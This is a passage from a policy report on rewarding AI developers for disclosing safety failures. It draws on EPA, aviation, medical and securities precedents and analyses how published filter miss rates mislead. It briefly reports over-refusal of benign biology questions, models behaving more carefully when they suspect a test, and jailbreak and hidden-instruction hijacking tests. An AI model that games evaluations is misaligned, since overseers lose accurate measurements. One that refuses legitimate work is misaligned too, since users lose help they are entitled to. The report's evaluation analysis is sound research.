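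*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) reports that the economist Robert Innes showed that self-reporting leads to more clean-up, because companies that keep quiet clean up only if they get caught. But Innes also found that a generous discount for self-reporting can lead companies to take less care to begin with.

### The EPA Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a discount of this kind in 1995. Its civil penalties usually have two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. Under the revised policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that reports its own violation can avoid the whole gravity part, but EPA can still collect the savings. A factory that skipped several months of waste sampling, for example, would owe what the sampling would have cost, so it would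 gain nothing by breaking the rule and confessing later. EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that reports itself.

The policy has nine conditions, which cover four main subjects:

- **Discovery.** The company must have found the violation through an audit or a compliance system. If it found it by chance, it gets only 75% off the gravity part. It gets nothing off if the law already required the monitoring that revealed the problem.
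- **Reporting.** It must tell EPA in writing within 21 days, before a regulator or outsider would probably have found the violation.
- **Repair.** It must fix the problem, usually within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.
- **Exclusions.** The policy doesn't cover repeat violations, breaches of a court or agency order, or violations that caused serious harm or may have created an "imminent and substantial endangerment".

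The developer with the leaky biology filter would find these terms hard to meet. EPA's 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so the two engineers' suspicions could be enough to start them. If the gap stayed open for five months, the developer would probably miss the repair deadline. And if a law required the developer to test for that gap, finding it would earn no discount. Legislators who want both compulsory tests and rewards for voluntary discovery would have to decide which problems developers must test for and which they can be rewarded for finding.

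The danger exclusion might also rule the filter out, although EPA seldom applies it. EHS Daily Advisor quotes the agency as saying it denied relief on that ground fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, a period in which nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures. One denial involved an employee's death and another an evacuation. The low number may mean the agency is lenient, or that companies with dangerous violations don't apply.

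The policy binds only EPA. It doesn't stop neighbours from suing over pollution or make audits secret, although the agency promises not to request audit reports routinely.

### What companies reported

Companies have used the policy steadily. In fiscal 2025, EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to its *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026). EPA concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year. In an early survey, 88% of responding companies said they would use the policy again, but the survey included only companies that had already chosen to use it.

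The number of disclosures is a poor measure of their importance. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that EPA found by its ordinary methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those EPA found. EPA highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities in one newsletter, and 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

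A missing record can matter more than a small leak, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines that EPA had proposed before applying any discount. These too suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. (The researchers had to classify the self-reported violations themselves, using case files, which leaves some room for error.)

One explanation is that the policy removes only the punitive part of the fine. A company that saved millions by not installing pollution controls would still have to pay those millions back, while one that forgot to file a form would have almost nothing to repay. Another explanation is that companies report trivial violations to appear cooperative and draw attention away from larger ones. An AI developer could similarly send an agency hundreds of harmless near misses and leave out the one its engineers were worried about.

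### Whether self-reporters improve

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) is the most careful test of what happens after a disclosure. Toffel and Short matched 688 US facilities that had reported violations with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The whole sample contained 19,986 facilities. They then counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks, among the facilities required to report them.

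Releases fell by 20% at the self-reporting facilities relative to the matched ones, or by 0.35 a year against an earlier average of 1.7. But the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was 7%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Matching cannot rule out that a new, better manager both reported a facility's violations and fixed its tanks. Toffel and Short also compared companies that used the policy with companies that didn't, so their results can't show what would have happened if EPA had offered no discount. For AI, the result is encouraging in that a report may indicate a careful developer, but it gives no reason to expect that filing one will make a careless developer improve.

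Researchers disagree about whether regulators reward the right companies. Toffel and Short found that inspectors visited self-reporters 17% less often afterwards, but did not reduce visits to facilities with poor records. Stafford also found fewer inspections after disclosure at hazardous-waste facilities, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. The two studies cover different laws and periods. If Stafford's result is typical, a company with much to hide could disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away. In a later theoretical paper, Stafford showed that companies may even replace deliberate compliance with self-policing, which could leave the environment worse off.

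It is also unclear whether companies will report without the threat of enforcement. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that didn't, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased its use. However, the second group included only companies whose violations had been discovered. It is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of inspections because it excludes companies that regulators left alone.

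Supervision also appears to matter after a company has made its report. Short's *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes research on facilities that had promised to police themselves, which found that regulators got better results by watching these companies than by warning them. A government that accepted an AI developer's report and then stopped checking would be giving up the part of the arrangement with the most evidence behind it.

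### Protecting the audit or excusing the violation

Many US states went further than EPA. Because their laws differed, they are the closest thing to a test of this report's three main positions. Some states gave companies a privilege that kept their environmental audits out of court and regulatory proceedings. Others gave complete immunity from penalties for violations that a company reported and corrected. EPA opposed both and threatened to withdraw some states' authority to enforce federal rules.

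Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, examined toxic emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states between 1989 and 2003. They compared emissions with and without each law, allowing for lasting differences between states and industries and for national trends. They estimated that:

- privilege reduced emissions by about 8% to 16%;
- complete immunity raised them by about 4.5% to 12%;
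- laws modelled on EPA's limited discount reduced them, though the estimates were statistically firm only in some versions of the analysis.

Guerrero and Innes attribute the difference to two opposing effects. Both kinds of protection encourage companies to look for problems, which they can then fix quickly, but also weaken the incentive to prevent them. Complete immunity weakens that incentive much more, because a company that reports an accident pays no penalty for it.

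This is the best available evidence for protecting the report but not the conduct, and it counts against immunity. In a state with both privilege and immunity, the two effects would largely cancel out, leaving emissions about 4% lower. But the estimates depend heavily on a few states and on differences in when the laws took effect, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege and only four states had privilege alone. States that chose to pass these laws may also have differed from other states in ways that changed over time. The paper is a conference draft, and its emissions figures come from the companies themselves.

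Regulators also still had plenty of evidence under privilege. It generally didn't cover documents that the law required companies to keep, and companies usually lost it if they didn't diligently correct violations. An AI law would work similarly if it protected a developer's voluntary analysis but left required test results open to discovery.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely cleared the ridge. Their airline warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to the rest of the industry.

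The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting scheme in 1975. Many pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has aviation experts but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976.

A pilot, mechanic or controller describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names before they add the report to a public database. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. The reporter also gets a limited waiver. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, provided that:

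- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA the report within ten days.

The protection for people who report aviation safety problems to NASA restricts how their reports can be used against them and reduces their penalties, but it falls short of immunity and does not cover cases of serious harm. People evidently value it, since NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

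A rise in reports may mean more mistakes or more honesty, so the number of reports can't show whether the reporting scheme has made flying safer. Every US pilot became eligible at once, which left no comparison group, and fatal airline accidents are too rare to reveal a small effect. Better engines, cockpit warnings of nearby terrain and improved training reduced accidents over the same decades. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating the scheme.

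Reporting can be very complete when the event is easy to recognise. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The agency collects reports from many sources, including at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

Yet even good reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA had already collected data on 85 events since late 2021 in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near that airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

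### Hospitals and confidential analysis

Congress applied a similar idea to medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed specialist body. Patients generally can't obtain that material in discovery or use it in court. Medical records and other information that exists separately remain available, so an injured patient can still sue and use them to prove the case.

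In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. AI developers could face the same dispute over which reports stay confidential if they had to file some under state law and could file others under a confidential federal scheme.

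Hospitals could choose whether to work with a patient safety organisation, and 59% of general hospitals did so, according to a 2019 survey by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. Of those, 80% said that the organisation's feedback had helped prevent further harm. The 80% figure reflects the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part and doesn't measure how many injuries the act prevented.

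Protection also doesn't guarantee that staff will report. The inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals' internal reporting systems had missed 86% of the harmful events that reviewers identified in Medicare patients' records. Staff often hadn't recognised the event as something to report. Reviewers found harm to about 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008, before the act's system was fully running, and to about 25% in October 2018. Many other things changed in that decade, but there is little sign of a large improvement.

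### Why protected apologies did not reduce lawsuits

Most US states also have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial, in the hope that patients who hear one will be less likely to sue. Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy ("I'm sorry this happened") but not admissions of fault.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested that hope in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of claims data from a national insurer that covered 90% of US doctors in one speciality. Apology laws made no substantial difference to the number or size of claims against doctors who regularly performed surgery. For those who didn't, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, probably because an apology can alert a patient to an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The patient can't quote the apology in court but can look for other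 evidence.

An earlier study, Ho and Liu's *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), reached a more favourable conclusion. It used a national database of malpractice payments and found faster settlements and smaller payments in severe cases. The database contains only claims that led to a payment, so it misses patients who sued and got nothing. The insurer's data include those patients but cover only one speciality.

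A use restriction can keep a report out of evidence, but potential plaintiffs can still read it. A developer that published a protected report might therefore face more lawsuits than one that said nothing, a risk its lawyers would notice. Victims would benefit, since some of them would learn that they had a claim.

The University of Michigan's hospitals did more than apologise, and had better results. In 2001 they began investigating errors, telling patients what they found and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) reported that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison hospital, and claims elsewhere in Michigan also fell during part of the period. Still, the hospitals disclosed their errors without asking patients to give up any rights in advance.

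### The year 2000 and Ohio's cybersecurity defence

In the late 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies knew about the problem but were afraid to say how ready they were, because a mistaken assurance could lead to a lawsuit. Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998, little more than a year before 2000.

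The act limited liability for statements about Year 2000 readiness, but not for computer failures. Anyone suing over a false statement had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. If a company labelled its statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", plaintiffs generally couldn't use it as proof that its contents were true. The act covered only statements made before mid-July 2001 and excluded filings with securities regulators. A separate law in 1999 limited some lawsuits over the failures.

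Few serious failures occurred, but that is weak evidence that the act worked. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, securities regulators required listed companies to report on their readiness, and some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. Conditions were also unusually favourable because every company had the same known flaw and the same fixed deadline, so Congress could write a narrow rule and let it expire. AI developers have no set date by which their filters must work, and the most important flaws may be ones nobody has identified.

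Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewards businesses for taking precautions and doesn't require disclosure. A business with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's, has an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. The business has to prove that it followed the programme, and it can still be sued for breach of contract. When the standard changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

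There is no good study of whether Ohio businesses became harder to hack. The design is attractive for AI because a developer would have to work on its filter as well as describe it. But Ohio could refer to detailed standards that thousands of organisations already used. No comparable standard tells a developer what miss rate is acceptable for a biology filter, and a defence based on a weak standard would protect developers whose filters work poorly.

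### Forecasts and boilerplate

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally prevents investors from suing a US company over a wrong forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. Even without good warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The act doesn't cover statements about present or past facts, or forecasts in a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it doesn't stop the government from suing.

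Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that more of them gave forecasts in the year after the act, and that the total number of forecasts rose. The forecasts were no less accurate than before. The study covers a single year in two fast-growing sectors, and other market changes could explain part of the rise, but it is fairly direct evidence that relief from liability can increase disclosure.

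A lawyer can protect a company's forecast by attaching warnings about every conceivable risk, and can reuse them each year. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the company had predicted that its losses on high-risk bonds would fall, about two months before announcing an $826 million charge. A federal appeals court found its warning vague and noted that the wording hadn't changed as the danger grew. American Express still won because the investors couldn't prove that its executives had known the forecast was false.

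That second route to protection rewards ignorance, because an executive who hasn't asked for the figures can't have actual knowledge of them. If a safe harbour for AI developers had the same rule, the company would have a reason to cancel the biologists' study.

Courts have set some limits. In a 2015 case about the electronics maker Harman, another appeals court held that a warning isn't meaningful if it misleads investors about what has already happened. By that reasoning, a developer that had found its filter missed 4% of harmful requests couldn't protect itself by writing that the filter "may not" catch every one.

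The threat of lawsuits also seems to improve the warnings. Nelson and Pritchard, in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), found that when risk warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. The promise of protection had worked mainly on these companies. The others improved only after regulators made the warnings compulsory in 2005, which narrowed the gap.

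Requiring companies to disclose risks also made their annual reports longer. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, with more boilerplate, and that risk warnings were one of three topics responsible for almost all of the growth. This is another reason to ask AI developers for figures, which are harder to pad than warnings.

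### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it protects | Main conditions | Main limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Companies, from the punitive part of a fine | Report within 21 days, repair usually within 60 | Serious harm, repeat violations, money saved | 20% fewer accidental releases among reporters, but no clear gain at those with poor records |
| State audit privilege | Audit reports, from use as evidence | Usually, diligent correction | Records required by law | Emissions about 8–16% lower |
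| State audit immunity | Companies, from penalties | Report and correct | Vary by state | Emissions about 4.5–12% higher |
| NASA aviation reports | Individuals, from fines and suspensions | Report within 10 days | Crimes, accidents, deliberate acts | About 100,000 reports a year; effect on accidents unknown |
| Patient safety act | Error analyses, from discovery and use in court | Send them to a listed organisation | Medical records, separate records | Participants approve; effect on injuries unknown |
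| Apology laws | Doctors' apologies, from use as evidence | None | Often, admissions of fault | No fall in claims in the best data; a rise for non-surgeons |
| Year 2000 act | Statements about readiness | A label, for the evidence rule | Knowing or reckless falsehoods | Effect unknown |
| Ohio cybersecurity defence | Companies, from tort claims over breaches | Follow a recognised standard | Contract claims | Effect unknown |
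| Securities safe harbour | Forecasts, from investors' lawsuits | Meaningful warnings, or no proof of actual knowledge | Statements of fact, first share sales | More forecasts, similar accuracy, much boilerplate |

### What would carry over to AI

Several of EPA's conditions would suit AI developers with little change. A deadline that starts with an employee's reasonable suspicion would make it harder for managers to delay by not asking questions. A repair deadline would close the main gap in the RISE Act. Taking back the savings would keep a developer from profiting by postponing a $400,000 retraining. The state results also suggest that protecting a voluntary analysis is better than excusing the violation.

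The small number of AI developers is a serious obstacle to copying disclosure programs from other fields. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but an AI developer's report would be much harder to disguise. Regulators would also find it harder to learn from patterns. Toffel and Short needed 688 self-reporting facilities to detect a 20% change, and no study of frontier developers will have a sample that large.

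A filter that checks millions of requests produces many small misses, which developers could report much as pilots report wrong turns. These reports could help engineers fix dosing errors or common jailbreaks. It is less clear that they would give warning of a biological attack, which may depend on one unusual request and a determined attacker. EPA and the FAA also withhold relief when serious harm has occurred. SB 3444 did the reverse by protecting developers only in the worst disasters, and nothing in the record of these schemes supports that design.

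The aviation and pollution schemes also depend on agencies that understand the reports they receive and can act on them. EPA can inspect a factory that reports too little, and the FAA can order airlines to change a procedure. In the United States, NIST could judge an AI developer's report but couldn't order a repair, while the attorneys general who enforce the state laws can sue but have few specialists in testing models. Congress would have to combine that expertise and authority before a discount could work as it does for pollution.

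EPA and the FAA, moreover, offer relief only from their own penalties, and the evidence on rules that affect private lawsuits is mixed.

NASA's system also protects individuals, which AI proposals often fail to do. An engineer who could report a gap in a filter to an outside body without a manager's approval would provide information that no reward for the company could elicit. Copying the FAA's waiver wouldn't be enough, because an AI engineer is more likely to fear dismissal than a government fine. Outside testers face a similar gap in protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practice. It recommends keeping these narrow enough to avoid a "liability gap". Protecting people who look for faults would not change the developer's liability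 for those faults.

Whatever Congress chose, it could avoid the mistake that left the effect of NASA's scheme unmeasured. An agency could test a sample of each developer's filters before the protection began, then repeat the tests every year with new cases. With so few companies, the tests wouldn't prove that the reward had caused any improvement, but they would show whether miss rates had fallen or developers were only filing more reports.

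## What a published failure rate can and cannot show

Proposals to reward disclosure assume that the disclosed figure is informative. Suppose a developer announces that its biology filter misses 4% of harmful requests. To interpret that number, a hospital or a judge would need to know what the developer counted as harmful, which requests it tried, how strictly it set the filter, which version it tested and when, and how much of the result could be due to chance.

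### What the figure has to specify

Results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate how much a failure rate depends on the definition of harm. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that on its own prompts, Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the most severe biology requests and 3% of "dual-use" ones, which could help either legitimate research or an attack. OpenAI also reports results from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, even with extra safeguards that OpenAI had left out of its own test.

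The two organisations measured different things. OpenAI counts an answer as safe if it doesn't break OpenAI's policy, whereas SecureBio counts refusals, including replies that avoid the substance of the question. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds that, under its BioTIER benchmark, models should refuse to answer some questions from the general public that verified researchers should be able to ask. OpenAI may consider some of those questions acceptable from anyone. In court, a plaintiff would accurately quote 17.1%, and OpenAI would just as accurately quote 0.2%.

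A filter's failure rates also depend on the threshold its developer chooses. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the filter blocks requests that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so developers should measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Developers sometimes merge the two rates. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a downloadable safety classifier an F1 score of 82.9% on one standard test and 79.3% on another. If a classifier catches C harmful requests, misses M and raises A false alarms, then

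F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A).

On a test with 100 harmful requests, a classifier that catches 71 and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 83%. A classifier that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 41 harmless requests gets the same score. Which one the developer had used would matter a great deal to a victim of an attack, because the first misses 29 harmful requests and the second misses none.

A published failure rate also needs a product version and a date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, so a miss rate for "the model" would be ambiguous. The date matters because developers sometimes correct their system cards after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5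 and Mythos 5 after two days because several figures named the wrong product. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose the biologists try 300 harmful requests and the filter catches all of them. It could still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the filter misses a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%:

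0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. BioTIER has 542 prompts, so even if all of them were harmful, a perfect score would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

A published failure rate is informative only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests that matter. Testing 300 rewordings of ten questions is closer to running ten independent trials than 300.

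Luck also affects tests that do find misses. If the filter misses 12 of 300 requests, the best estimate is 4%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 7%. OpenAI's table gives a figure of 0.2% for severe requests but not the number of prompts. One miss in 500 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, while 20 misses in 10,000 would make anything above 0.3% unlikely.

A poor filter has a good chance of getting a perfect score on a small test. A filter that misses 4% of harmful requests has a 13% chance of catching 50 in a row and a 44% chance of catching 20. If a law rewarded published results regardless of how many cases the developer had tried, it would favour the companies that tested least.

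### A hundred million requests a day

Even precise rates can mislead when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its filter misses 1% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 990 | 10 |
| 99,999,000 harmless | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

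Only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. If staff spent two minutes on each flag, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days to read them all.

A single flag in this system is weak evidence that the developer knew the user was dangerous. The share of flags that are correct rises quickly as the danger becomes more common. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning. If a classifier with the same two error rates flagged users for those signs, about six in ten of its flags would be correct. Repeated flags on one person, like the 377 that Adam Raine's parents allege, are stronger evidence still, unless the same harmless habit triggered all of them.

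The developer also can't easily count its misses in live traffic, because the tool doesn't flag the requests it misses. In this example, staff would have to read about 10 million unflagged requests to find one that was harmful. For rare dangers, a miss rate measured in testing is usually the only one available.

### When several layers fail together

A developer that combines several safety tools can multiply their miss rates to get a combined rate only if the tools' errors are independent. Suppose the model itself answers 5% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 4%. If the errors are independent, 0.2% get past both (0.05 × 0.04). Otherwise, the 5% must be multiplied by the filter's miss rate on the harmful requests that the model answers. If that rate is 40%, 2% get past both, ten times as many. In the worst case, the model answers every harmful request that the filter misses,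 and 4% get past both.

Errors often coincide because a harmful request that looks harmless, such as one worded as routine laboratory troubleshooting, can get past every layer. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike. That probably helps, but it can't make the errors independent when the request itself is hard to recognize as harmful.

Some arrangements of layers even increase the number of misses. In OpenAI's monitoring system, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then determines which ones to block. Suppose a second check like this correctly clears 99% of the false alarms in the earlier example and wrongly clears 1% of the harmful requests that reach it. False alarms fall from about 100,000 a day to 1,000, and about half of the remaining flags are correct. But the number of harmful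 requests that get through doubles, from 10 to about 20, because a request is now blocked only if both checks flag it.

Testing all the layers together is the safest approach, but it can hide the failure of one of them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that used requests for help evading DNA order screening. With production safeguards on, every variant refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, whereas previous models had refused them all. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October. Before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

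A published miss rate of zero for the whole system would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the result depended almost entirely on the classifiers. That matters because an attacker may get around the classifiers, and OpenAI may relax them for trusted users. A useful disclosure therefore needs the combined rate and the rate for each main layer.

### Why real rates differ from tested ones

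How often a safety tool raises false alarms depends on who is using it. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the other models answered. One refusal doesn't establish a rate. But an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, would be almost useless to a laboratory that asks such questions all day.

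Safeguards also change after release, sometimes within days. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on the same models:

- Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign and borderline questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November. It continued to refuse about 99% of the hazardous ones.
- Grok 4.7, made by xAI, refused 88.5% of hazardous requests in early October and about 80% a month later, so its miss rate rose from 11.5% to about 20%.
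- In earlier tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous requests to refusing 74%.

SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus and Grok to the filters around the models. A system card usually describes the safeguards at launch, so if someone is hurt in November, neither the plaintiff nor the developer should rely on a miss rate from September without checking what changed in between. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, a rule that would also suit published miss rates.

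A published miss rate will also understate misses in ordinary use if the model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the problem "may be more prevalent than we believe". Nobody knows how large a correction to make. The problem probably affects measurements of a model's own refusals more than those of a simple classifier, which only labels the text it receives.

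Determined adversaries are the hardest to represent in a test, because they can see what a filter blocks and try something else. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't cover any other techniques attackers find after this one is blocked.

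OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra cover new attacks better than a fixed list of known attacks would. Half the prompts in its standard jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and other tests let the attacker adapt after each answer. OpenAI also reports results by number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a person with a new idea and several months to work on it may do better than any attacker in these tests.

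### What the latest system cards report

The main developers publish quite different kinds of figures.

| Model and date | Misses | False alarms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's prompts (September 2026) | 0.2% severe, 3% dual-use | 2.2% | Covers the model without its classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's prompts (September 2026) | 17.1% | 4.7% | SecureBio's definition of harm differs from OpenAI's |
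| Fable 5 after updates (July and August 2026) | Under 1% | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted | Misses are for one known technique; the reduction has no starting rate |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No "critical severity" jailbreak found | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch, more likely than with Opus 5 | A ranking instead of a rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro | Described as low | Automated tests, reported as changes |

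OpenAI gives the most usable numbers and the clearest warnings about them. It built many of its general safety tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also warns against comparing scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. For its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, it adds that finding no failures doesn't prove the model will behave well elsewhere. It gives 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak results but not for its biology refusal table.

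OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), only 75 days later. Mowshowitz credits the company with plainly reporting that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and that it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. A disclosure rule should encourage companies to report this kind of bad news, and OpenAI did so voluntarily while California was suing it.

Anthropic more often describes how its safeguards have changed. An 85% reduction in diverted requests could mean a fall from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%, and the difference would matter to a hospital. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ranks three models' safeguards by how readily they trigger. In the Fable 5.2 card of 9 November, it wrote that it had "continued to reduce false positives". The numbers needed to judge that statement came from an outside organization, SecureBio, whose measurements of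 Opus 5.5 are consistent with it.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers an older model than the others. It lists automated safety results as increases or decreases from Gemini 3.0 Pro, and refers readers to another card for its methods and policies. A reader can tell whether the model improved but not how often it fails. In 2025 an AI governance expert criticised Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as meager, and Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The expert warned that specialised versions of a model can behave quite differently from the original.

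These figures can't support a ranking of the three companies. The best comparison comes from BioTIER, a test that was run on all three models. Opus 5.5 missed about 1% of hazardous requests in early November but failed to answer 43% of the benign and borderline ones. Grok 4.7 missed about 20% and failed to answer only 1% to 3%. GPT-6 Astra was in between, at 17.1% and 4.7%, although SecureBio tested it earlier, before its release. A company that published only one of its two rates could look like the best or the worst of the three, depending on which one it published.

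Some outside test results describe a different system from the one the public uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results don't show what the public version would do. A plaintiff could use such a test to show how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, but not how often those safeguards fail.

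### Easy tests, averages and long lists

If a published figure brought legal protection, a developer could choose an easy test, or run several tests and publish the best result. Suppose its filter misses 4% of harmful requests and the developer runs five separate tests of 50 harmful requests each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one test finds no misses, in which case the developer could truthfully report a test with a perfect score. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

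Averages can hide a weakness that the developer knows about. Suppose the filter misses 12 of 300 requests worded as troubleshooting, or 4%, and 1 of 700 direct requests. The overall miss rate is 1.3%. If the developer added another 9,000 direct requests, the overall rate would probably fall below 0.3%, even though the filter hadn't changed. Weighting can reduce this problem. OpenAI averages GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity scores across eight sources of test cases and gives each type equal or similar weight, so a large, easy source doesn't dominate the average. A reader still needs the separate results to find the weakest source.

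A developer can also disclose too much. If the law protected it from liability for any limitation it mentioned, its lawyers would mention every limitation they could imagine, as they do in companies' financial forecasts. The gap in the biology filter might be item 143 in a list of 200, with no indication that engineers had observed it. Even people who read system cards closely skip such material. Mowshowitz, who reviews them at length, leaves out predictable passages included "in case something goes wrong".

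Legislators could limit protection to weaknesses for which the developer has published a specific measured rate alongside the description. Developers should still list limitations they can't measure, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, because regulators need to know about them. But a warning without a measurement takes almost no effort to write, so it shouldn't reduce the damages a victim can recover.

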